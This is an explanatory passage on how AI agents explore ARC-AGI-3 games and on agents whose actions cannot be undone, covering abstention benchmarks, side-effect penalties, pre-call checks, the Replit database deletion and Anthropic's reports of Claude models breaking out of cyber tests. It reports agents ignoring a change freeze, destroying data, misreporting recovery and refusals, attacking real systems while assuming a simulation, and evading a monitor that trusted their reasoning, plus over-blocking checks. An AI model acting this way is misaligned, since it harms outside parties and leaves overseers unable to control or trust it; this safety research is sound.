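Most of the agents in these experiments started with little or no knowledge of their task and relied on random actions to learn what worked. An agent built on a large language model starts with much more knowledge because the model was trained on vast amounts of text. Before its first move, it can roughly predict how a wall, a lever or a moving guard is likely to behave. It can also explore by reasoning, forming a hypothesis about what an action does, choosing a move to test it, and using the result to plan.

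Prior knowledge can make a hopeless problem easy. The hidden combination lock, for example, is hopeless only if every code is equally likely. Someone who knows that many people use a birthday would try birthdays first.

Developers usually leave the model's weights unchanged while it plays, so the agent keeps what it learns about a game only as text or stored reasoning. The software around the model, called the harness, passes it observations, executes its actions and stores its notes, so the harness also determines what the agent can remember.

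### Games without instructions

*ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) describes a benchmark of the same name, made up of 135 small video games with no stated rules or goal. At each turn, the agent sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colors. It can press one of up to five keys, click on a cell or, in some games, undo its last move. Nothing changes until it acts. The first level of each game is easy and introduces the basic mechanics, and later levels combine what the agent learned in earlier ones.

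The designers avoided words, numbers, familiar symbols and similarities to existing games. They also tried to prevent success by luck. They aimed for random play to solve a level at most once in 10,000 attempts, and random play could not solve any level after the first in a test of a million steps. First levels can be easier. In one game, random play wins the first level once in 355 attempts.

Ten members of the public tried each game, and the designers considered only games that at least two of them finished the first time they played. Of the 135 games, 25 are public. The other 110 are private and harder, and the organization tests commercial models on half of those, called the "semi-private" set.

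The score depends on how many actions the agent needs compared with people. If h is the median number of actions among the people who completed a level, and a is the agent's number, the score for that level is

(h / a)²

Suppose the median person needed 20 actions to finish a level. An agent that takes 25 actions scores (20/25)² = 64 percent, and one that takes 40 actions scores 25 percent. The test stops at five times the human median, here 100 actions, when finishing the level would score 4 percent. An agent that beats the median can score slightly more than 100 percent on a level, up to a cap, but not on a whole game.

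Later levels count for more. In a five-level game, the weights are 1/15, 2/15, 3/15, 4/15 and 5/15. An agent that scores 64 percent on each of the first three levels and fails the fourth gets 6/15 × 64 = 25.6 percent for the game.

A score of 100 percent is well above a typical person's score, because people who gave up on a level don't count towards its median. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates that the average human tester scored 48 percent on the public games.

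### Wrong theories in the spring

When the benchmark launched in March 2026, the best model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.5 percent on the semi-private games. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.4 percent and GPT-5.4 scored 0.2 percent. An agent that finished only the first of five levels in every game, using as many actions as people did, would have scored 6.7 percent. The models either failed most first levels or needed far more actions than people to finish them.

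Two newer models did no better. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* gives scores of 0.43 percent for GPT-5.5 and 0.18 percent for Claude Opus 4.7. To find out why, the organization compared 160 recorded games and the models' reasoning with a correct strategy for each game. It used AI tools for the first analysis, and a person checked the findings.

The most common failure was to identify what an action did but not its purpose in the game. In one game, Opus had identified by the fourth step that one key rotated a container, and by the sixth that another poured paint. It never formed the plan it needed, which was to rotate the container and then pour paint to copy a pattern.

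Prior knowledge could also mislead the models. They mistook unfamiliar games for Tetris, Frogger, Breakout or Pong and spent their moves testing rules that didn't apply. Success sometimes made this worse. In another game, Opus wrongly believed that a click teleported its character, but the first level was forgiving enough that it still finished in 37 actions. The second level required pushing objects and matching shapes, and Opus kept clicking on the targets and never recovered.

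Opus tended to settle on a theory too early. GPT-5.5 considered more theories, often including the right one, but didn't commit to any of them long enough to make a plan. A larger ε would not have fixed either problem, because neither was caused by too few random moves.

### What the harness threw away

In July, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8 percent on the semi-private games and 13.3 percent on the easier public ones. OpenAI reviewed the model's attempts and concluded that the harness caused much of its confusion.

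After every action, the harness discarded the model's private reasoning, including its plans and conclusions. The model could still see its past moves and the short notes that went with them, but it had to work out the game again at every turn. The harness also deleted the oldest messages once the conversation exceeded 175,000 characters. Each picture has 4,096 cells, so at one character per cell, at most 42 pictures fit within that limit. In a long game, the model would lose its record of the early levels.

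OpenAI's researchers ran the public games again, this time keeping the model's reasoning from earlier turns and having it summarize old parts of the conversation instead of deleting them. The score rose from 13.3 to 38.3 percent, and the model produced about a sixth as much text. It spent less time thinking before each move because it no longer had to start its reasoning over.

The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports ARC Prize's response that its official scores use a standard setup without provider-specific settings to make comparisons fair. Both positions are reasonable, because the standard setup tests whether a model can decide for itself what to write down, while OpenAI's tests how well the model plays with the memory it has in the company's own products.

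This test also suggests a partial explanation for the spring results. ARC Prize had used its standard harness for them, so GPT-5.5 may have kept returning to old theories partly because it no longer had access to its reasons for rejecting them. Forgetting is less likely to explain Opus's wrong theory about a teleporting character, since that theory survived from one level to the next.

### From 63 to 99.9 percent

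GPT-6 Astra, released in September, came close to a perfect score. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* compares two harnesses on the semi-private games. In the standard one, the model carries forward only the notes it chooses to keep. The other, called the Provider Adapter, preserves its private reasoning between turns and condenses long conversations. The model can also spend more or less effort on reasoning, and ARC Prize tested six settings:

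| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Harness that preserves reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

With its reasoning preserved and effort at the maximum, Astra used fewer actions than the median person on 96 percent of levels, and about half as many on average. This surprised the organizers, who had expected AI to need far more exploration than people even once it could finish the games. Instead, frontier models tend either to misunderstand a game or to play it about as efficiently as people.

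As it explored, Astra kept notes on each game in its own shorthand, recording positions, rules, controls and the next steps of its plan. In a further test, where it could also run code, it wrote a small set of programs for each game. For a maze with guards, it first wrote a program to find a path, then added others for combat and for moving patrols. It used another program to check its predictions against what happened.

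Other models have since caught up. ARC Prize's *Results* lists GPT-6.2 at 100 percent in November, Gemini 4 Carbon at 99.1 and Claude Fable 5.2 at 97.7. Scores with the standard harness are lower. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports 49.8 percent for Gemini 4 Argon, 70.3 for GPT-6.2 Astra and 81.2 for Fable 5.2, the highest so far. Argon scores 97.5 percent with its reasoning preserved.

The spring finding that frontier models can't explore unfamiliar games is therefore out of date. Many smaller or cheaper models still can't, including some that do well on puzzles that provide all the information at the start. In ARC-AGI-2, the previous benchmark in the series, a model sees a few examples of a pattern and has to produce the next one. Inkling 2 Small scores 81.7 percent on ARC-AGI-2 but only 2.6 percent on ARC-AGI-3, and an October version of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scores 78.1 percent and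 5.8 percent.

### How much of the gain comes from memory

A player in these games needs memory even when the picture shows every object on the board, because the picture doesn't show the rules. In POMDP terms, the rules are a hidden part of the state that stays the same for the whole game, like the type of patient in a latent MDP. Each move reveals a little about the rules. An agent that forgets what its moves revealed has to repeat them, and every repetition lowers its score.

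This also explains why deleting old messages is so harmful. An agent can play Pong from a few recent frames, but in ARC-AGI-3 it may need a rule from the first level to solve the last. A summary can keep the rule and drop the pictures that revealed it, much as a belief state replaces a full history.

Astra's results are strong evidence that memory limited its score, because the model and the games were the same in both harnesses. With preserved reasoning, Astra scored 96.7 percent even with no reasoning effort. Without preserved reasoning, maximum effort raised the score only to 62.7 percent, so thinking more at each turn did not make up for losing access to earlier thoughts.

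However, the comparison doesn't isolate the value of information. The standard harness lets the model keep any note it likes, so Astra could in principle have written down everything it needed. It scored lower with this harness partly because it failed to predict which facts would matter later. Models differ in this skill. Fable 5.2 beats GPT-6.2 Astra by 11 points with the standard harness but scores slightly lower than Astra with preserved reasoning.

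OpenAI trains its models to work with their earlier reasoning available, so a harness that removes it also puts them in an unfamiliar situation. A model trained to rely on written notes might lose much less performance. Astra's results may be a sign of this. In the standard harness, it scored twice as high with no reasoning effort as with low effort, possibly because a model that can't reason privately puts more of its thinking in its visible reply, which the harness keeps.

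OpenAI's July test also introduced preserved reasoning and summaries together, and the company gives no separate score for each. Preserved reasoning restores the model's plans, while summaries restore old observations and shorten the conversation, which can itself improve performance. The switch from a limit of 175,000 characters to one of 175,000 tokens (the units in which a model reads text) probably made little difference, because almost all of the text consists of grids in which each character is one token.

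Some harnesses add much more than memory. In *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues had each model write the rules of a game as a program, test the program's predictions against past moves, and use it to plan its moves. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 95.4 percent on the public games with this harness, compared with 13.3 percent in the official test and 38.3 percent in OpenAI's. But whenever the model scored below 80 percent on a game, the researchers ran the game again with more reasoning effort and kept the better result. The benchmark's human testers didn't get a second attempt.

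A harness designed around a few games may also fail on others. *ARC-AGI-3* reports that one research team's harness raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0 to 97.1 percent in a variant of one game but left it at 0 in another. Results on the private games are more informative because designers can't adapt a harness to them.

Such methods can still work on hidden games with a much smaller model. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes an entry to the 2026 ARC Prize competition that used an open model on a single graphics processor without internet access. Each agent tests hypotheses with short series of moves. It records confirmed rules, rejected hypotheses and useful scripts in files, which remain available when the conversation grows too long for the model. The entry scored 75.6 percent on the competition's public leaderboard. It had no learned exploration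 policy, and the model's weights never changed in response to the test games.

These results show that an agent can explore efficiently without visiting most states, but they don't show how general that ability is. Private games prevent a model from memorizing solutions, though developers could still train it on many similar games. The ARC Prize Foundation believes that something like this happened with its two earlier benchmarks, deliberately or not. In one test, Gemini 3 correctly translated numbers into the benchmark's colors without being told the code. If the newest models have practiced on similar games, their scores are weaker evidence of how they would explore a different kind of environment.

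### Undo, extra lives and restarts

The games are also deterministic. If a key rotates an object once, it will do so again in the same situation, so a single test can show what an action does. Nothing changes between moves, however long the model thinks. ARC Prize acknowledges that the games' fixed rules and goals don't represent the complexity of the real world.

Players can lose, but only temporarily. Some games have an undo action, and at least one gives the player three lives. Human testers could restart the current level at any time, and some did so after finding a solution, to finish in fewer moves. *ARC-AGI-3* doesn't specify whether AI agents can also restart. Even if they can't, failing a level only lowers their score and doesn't affect the next game.

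Pressing an unfamiliar button to learn what it does is a good strategy in ARC-AGI-3, but it leaves the agent's fate to chance in Heaven or Hell, where the first press determines the whole outcome. We can't tell from the models' scores whether they would notice this difference and look for a safer test first.

The scoring rule can favor the less careful agent because it counts a fatal move and a harmless one equally. On a level where the median person needs 20 actions, an agent that loses a life but finishes in 25 actions scores 64 percent, while an agent that avoids every danger but takes 40 actions scores 25 percent. The designers argue that an agent that takes fewer actions also faces fewer hazards.

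## Tests and incidents with agents whose actions cannot be undone

Language-model agents now send messages, move money and delete files, but much of their training and testing takes place where these actions have no lasting effect. In ARC-AGI-3, for example, a player who loses a level can go on to the next game. Li, Fung and colleagues (2026), in *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents*, cataloged 40 benchmarks of whether agents behave safely and found them concentrated in sandboxes, which are closed imitations of real systems. To compare models fairly, testers have to start each one from the same state, so they restore any file that one model deletes before testing the next. Each test task is therefore an episode that ends with a reset. Li and colleagues point out that outside the sandbox, a filter can block a harmful sentence but can't take back an email or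 a payment.

### Sorting actions by how to undo them

Zhai, Li and Wang (2026), in *Revisable by Design*, sort an agent's actions into four classes. Some change nothing. Reversible actions have an exact inverse, compensable ones can only be made good at some cost, and irreversible ones allow no acceptable remedy. Suppose an agent prepares a customer's visit on May 14:

| Step | How to undo it | Class |
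|---|---|---|
| Look up the customer's address | Nothing to undo | No change |
| Save a draft agenda | Delete the file | Reversible |
| Book a hotel room | Cancel and pay a fee | Compensable |
| Email the date to the customer | Send a correction | Compensable |
| Pay a nonrefundable deposit for lunch | Impossible | Irreversible |

The customer then moves the visit to May 21. The agenda can stay, but the agent has to pay the hotel's fee and send a correction, and the deposit is lost. Zhai and colleagues point out that no planner, however good, can avoid these consequences once the agent has acted. The agent could have avoided them by asking the customer to confirm the date before it booked the room.

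The algorithm finds the first action that conflicts with the new request, keeps everything before it (here, the address and the agenda), and redoes the rest. In 1,008 runs with simulated tools, the results were about as good as after a complete restart, which wasted 14.6 times as many steps.

Real actions are harder to classify than this table suggests. Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, set three conditions for exact restoration:

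- A full record of the earlier state exists.
- The agent can write that state back without anyone's help.
- No outsider has seen, received or acted on the change.

Waghmare and Sufi put an email to a customer in the most serious of their five classes because it fails the third condition, but Zhai and colleagues count it as compensable. Waghmare and Sufi's draft list covers 536 agent tools. Of the 203 that do more than read, 115 are in the most serious class. When one of the two authors reviewed a sample with AI assistance, only 75 of the 148 new ratings matched the draft, and 67 were higher than the draft's.

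Undoing an action can cause new damage. If an agent edits a file, a colleague adds a paragraph, and the agent then restores its saved copy, the restore deletes the colleague's paragraph. The restored file matches the original, so a test that only compares the two would pass.

An irreversible action is a trap only if it rules out good outcomes. Paying the correct invoice is irreversible and harmless, so an agent can't be both safe and useful by refusing everything it can't undo. It has to recognize when there is a reason not to act.

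### Holding back in AgentAbstain

Suppose a traveler asks an agent to cancel a flight and rebook a window seat on the next departure. A careful agent checks for a free seat before it cancels anything. *AGENTABSTAIN* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports models that canceled the flight, found no suitable alternative, and then told the traveler that the rebooking had failed.

The benchmark contains 263 pairs of tasks in 42 sandboxed environments. In one version of each pair the agent should act, while in the other a single changed detail gives it a reason to refuse or ask a question. For example, the request may leave out necessary information or contradict itself, a tool may fail, or two records may conflict. A program generated the tasks. Three people checked a sample of 100 pairs, and each rated at least 94 as well designed.

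An agent passes a pair only if it handles both versions correctly. Always acting and always refusing both score 0 percent, and acting at random scores at most 25 percent. Liu and colleagues tested 17 models:

| Model | Acts when it should | Holds back when it should | Passes both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 90.5% | 65.4% | 59.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 76.5% | 79.0% | 59.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 91.7% | 43.6% | 39.7% |
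| Average of all 17 | 80.6% | 59.1% | 45.7% |

When the right choice was to hold back, the agents went ahead without objecting in 19.7 percent of runs. In another 17.8 percent, they left out the critical action but never said they were refusing, so the user might not learn that anything was wrong. In 115 runs, or 2.6 percent, the agent acted and then claimed to have refused, which would give a user who relied on its reply no reason to look for the damage. Of these runs, 98 were in tasks that called for a change to files, accounts or other records. GPT-5.1 acted and then claimed to have refused in about one in ten such tasks.

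Missing information explains only some of the failures. In 74 percent of the failed runs on tasks where the problem surfaced partway through, the agent had received a tool result that revealed it and continued anyway.

The agents were also no more careful when a mistake would change something. They refused in 63 percent of the tasks that called for a change and 62 percent of those that only asked for information. This is weak evidence that training in resettable environments taught the agents that changes don't matter, because the benchmark doesn't compare models with different training and many of the changes in it are easy to reverse.

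The models date from May 2026 or earlier, and each attempted every task only once. Newer models may do better, but earlier generations did not improve consistently. Claude and Gemini models improved at holding back by 13 and 22 percentage points respectively, while GPT-5 and DeepSeek models got better at acting but worse at holding back.

### Penalties for lasting side effects

Designers can also give an agent a reason to avoid permanent changes that its task doesn't mention. One such method, which Waghmare and Sufi cite as a forerunner of their own work, is a relative reachability penalty. It subtracts points when the agent's actions make states unreachable that would otherwise have stayed within reach. In its simplest form, the penalty is

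(1/N) · Σ max(0, R(b, s) − R(c, s))

where N is the number of states and the sum is over all states s. The current state is c, and b is the state the environment would be in if the agent had done nothing. R(x, s) is 1 if the agent can get from x to s, and 0 otherwise.

Suppose an agent manages three files, each of which is either present or permanently deleted. The agent can reach all eight possible states at the start. After it deletes one file, it can reach only four, so the penalty is (8 − 4)/8 = 0.5. If the designer multiplies the penalty by 10, the agent deletes a file only if doing so earns more than 5 points. With a backup, every state stays reachable and the penalty is zero. Because the penalty is measured against the baseline b, the agent is not penalized for the loss of a file that a colleague would have deleted anyway.

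The formula weights all states equally, so a temporary file counts as much as the only copy of a customer list. It also doesn't account for an email unless the state includes what the recipient knows. It requires knowing which states lead to which others, but with 300 files there are already about 2 × 10⁹⁰ states, so a practical version has to estimate reachability. If the agent hasn't yet learned that a deletion is permanent, its estimate won't show this.

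### Checks before a tool call

For language-model agents, a separate program can check each tool call before it takes effect. *POLAR* (Kang, Cho and colleagues, 2026) does this with a handwritten list of how to undo each action and how much is lost by undoing it. An action with an exact inverse scores up to 1, an irreversible one scores 0, and POLAR blocks any action that scores below 0.8. If the listed loss from canceling a booking is 0.1, the booking scores 0.9 and goes ahead. If the loss is 0.3, the booking scores 0.7 and is blocked.

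Kang and colleagues tried this with six models in simulated customer service for an airline, a shop and a telecom company. The average task score rose in only 8 of the 18 combinations of model and business. Llama 3.1 8B improved from 0.29 to 0.47 in the airline tasks, but Qwen3.5-27B, one of the strongest agents, fell from 0.38 to 0.17 in the shop tasks, possibly because a strong agent makes fewer mistakes, so more of the refused calls were ones the customer wanted. Kang and colleagues caution that these scores, which measure completed tasks, don't show how much harm the check prevented.

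Waghmare and Sufi's check requests a person's approval for an action instead of refusing it. It does this when a mistake would be hard to undo, however familiar the action is, whereas the agents with mentor guarantees ask when a situation is unfamiliar. The two researchers applied the check to 2,158 recorded runs of an older model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet. In 29 of these runs, an attack using instructions hidden in the data had succeeded and the harmful action could be identified. The check would have stopped all 29 actions for approval, compared with 18 for a simple rule that requires approval for everything except reading.

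The other 11 depend on treating a web page visit as a possible leak, because the address an agent requests can carry private data out. In 1,209 harmless runs, the check would have required a person's approval 1,904 times, nine more than the simple rule. These are replays, so they don't show whether a person would have refused the harmful requests or what the agent would have tried next.

### A deleted database

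In July 2025, an AI agent on Replit, a platform where people build software by describing what they want, deleted an app's live database. The app belonged to SaaStr, a community for software businesses, whose founder, Jason Lemkin, had been testing the platform. The AI Incident Database dates the deletion to July 18. According to SaaStr, the deleted database held records on 1,206 executives and a similar number of companies.

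SaaStr had ordered a freeze on all changes and repeated the order eleven times in capital letters. The agent kept making changes, and after some database queries returned no results, it ran commands that destroyed the data. The test and live versions of the app shared a database, although SaaStr had assumed they were separate. Fortune (2025) reported that the agent, when questioned, wrote that it had acted without authorization.

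The agent also wrongly told SaaStr that it had destroyed every earlier version and that recovery was impossible. The deletion was reversible because a backup existed, and SaaStr got its data back. The agent had no access to Replit's documentation on backups. If SaaStr had relied on the agent's answer, it could have lost the data permanently.

Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion "unacceptable" in a post that NDTV quotes, and promised to separate test data from live data. According to Replit's current documentation, the agent's sessions now connect to a development database. The same commands would therefore normally destroy only test data, even if an agent ignored its instructions. SaaStr still doubted that the platform could enforce a complete freeze.

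### Tests that reached real systems

In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of a test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for AI models and data. Anthropic then searched the records of its own cybersecurity tests. Its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes three cases in which Claude models gained access to outside systems. In September, Anthropic added a fourth case and published a longer analysis.

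In each case, the model had to break into a fictional target and find a hidden piece of information. According to its instructions, it was in a simulation without internet access, but because of a configuration error it could reach the internet.

| Model | What it did outside the test | How it interpreted signs that the systems were real |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published harmful software that 15 outside systems installed, then entered a security company's database | Treated them as part of a simulation |
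| Claude Opus 4.7 | Attacked a company with nearly the same name as the fictional target, copied user data and deleted a record | Recognized a real company but assumed it belonged to the exercise |
| Internal research model | Broke into an outside organization's system | Concluded that the internet was a replica, but later recognized a real company and stopped |
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Took control of an outside machine and read one person's private data | Almost never considered that the machine might be unrelated |

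Whether the systems are real is a hidden part of the state. Suppose a model starts out 99 percent sure that it is in a simulation, then sees ten independent signs, each twice as likely on the real internet as in a simulation. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the systems are real rises from 1 percent to 91 percent.

Mythos 5 did not revise its view in this way. During the run, it described only about 1 percent of the results of its actions as coming from real systems. When Anthropic later showed these results one at a time to separate copies of the model, the copies judged that 79 percent came from real systems.

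A perfect simulation would produce the same signs as the real internet, so no evidence could tell an agent whether its target was real. A careful agent would still consider what happens if it is wrong. Mythos 5 once estimated a 5 percent chance that its target was real. When asked why it was going ahead anyway, it lowered the estimate to between 1 and 2 percent. If solving the exercise earns 1 point and attacking a real system loses 100, going ahead has an expected value of 0.95 − 5 = −4.05 points at 5 percent. Even at 1 percent, the expected value is −0.01.

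Anthropic also replayed parts of the run with altered evidence. When it strengthened the signs of a real system just before Mythos 5 committed to publishing the software, the model acknowledged that the target might be real in about 88 percent of replays, up from about 11 percent. But it still went ahead in about 45 percent of replays, as often as before. It abandoned its original route every time only when told explicitly that the system was on the public internet, and in 22 percent of those replays it then looked for a simulated one.

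A reminder to stay within the task stopped the model in 90 percent of replays when it came immediately before the next action, but in 40 percent when it came three turns earlier. Anthropic suspects that the model's recent actions made it more likely to continue in the same direction.

Some models might have stopped if stopping had been easier. The early Opus 4.6 accidentally made its target unreachable and tried to end the task, but the command didn't work. It tried to give up seven more times. In replays that began after the internal research model's target had shut down, Anthropic gave the model a working way to quit, and it quit within four turns every time.

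Safeguards would have caught some of this behavior. A check that Anthropic uses in its coding product would have blocked 66 percent of Mythos 5's actions and 55 percent of Opus 4.7's, but only 7 percent of the internal model's. A different monitor, which reviews records afterwards, flagged about 50 percent of Mythos 5's actions when it couldn't read the model's reasoning, but only about 1 percent when it could, because the reasoning firmly stated that everything was simulated and the monitor accepted this.

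### How often this happens, and why

These cases show that agents can damage real systems while pursuing an ordinary task or test. They are much weaker evidence about what a model usually does. In July, Anthropic found it encouraging that its newest model had stopped once it recognized a real company. But when Anthropic replayed the run from that point, the model stopped within ten actions only 5.5 percent of the time. Anthropic had also described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, but in September it concluded that the models had reasoned in a biased way and acted recklessly.

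The number of incidents doesn't provide a rate either. Anthropic's first search covered 141,006 test runs and missed the fourth case. A later search of about 481 million records found no others as serious. The four cases involved seven runs, but dividing seven by either number would be misleading, because most of the runs searched may never have given the model a chance to reach an outside system. For Replit, there is no count of similar sessions in which nothing went wrong.

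Such incidents can also occur without false instructions or accidental internet access. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions a separate test in which the UK AI Security Institute deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access, and the model also took unauthorized actions there.

Tests that measure how often a model takes harmful actions may not show how it would act on a real system. Anthropic built a simulated version of the Mythos 5 case and ran it 150 times. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82 percent of runs, while two newer models, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, did so in 31 and 33 percent. The newer models took these actions only after stating that the environment was simulated, and this time they were right. We can't tell from these runs how the newer models would act on a real system that they mistook for a simulation.

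Anthropic suggests training may have contributed to the mistake. Many of its training environments are simulations, so a model that is unsure whether its situation is real might tend to assume it is simulated. In about 0.025 percent of Mythos 5's training episodes, the model excused reckless or dishonest behavior on the grounds that nothing was real. But this behavior did not become more common during training, and Anthropic found no single root cause.

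Anthropic did find that training can reduce biased reasoning. Some of its training tasks are impossible, and the model earns a reward only if it accepts this and stops. Anthropic left early versions of these tasks out of Mythos 5's final training, which it now considers a mistake. It later trained another version from the same intermediate stage with more of these tasks. On a scale from 1 to 10, where 10 is the most biased, that version averaged 2.8, compared with 4.1 for Mythos 5. The experiment doesn't show whether training with resets caused the incidents, because it changed what the model earned rewards for, not whether its environments reset.
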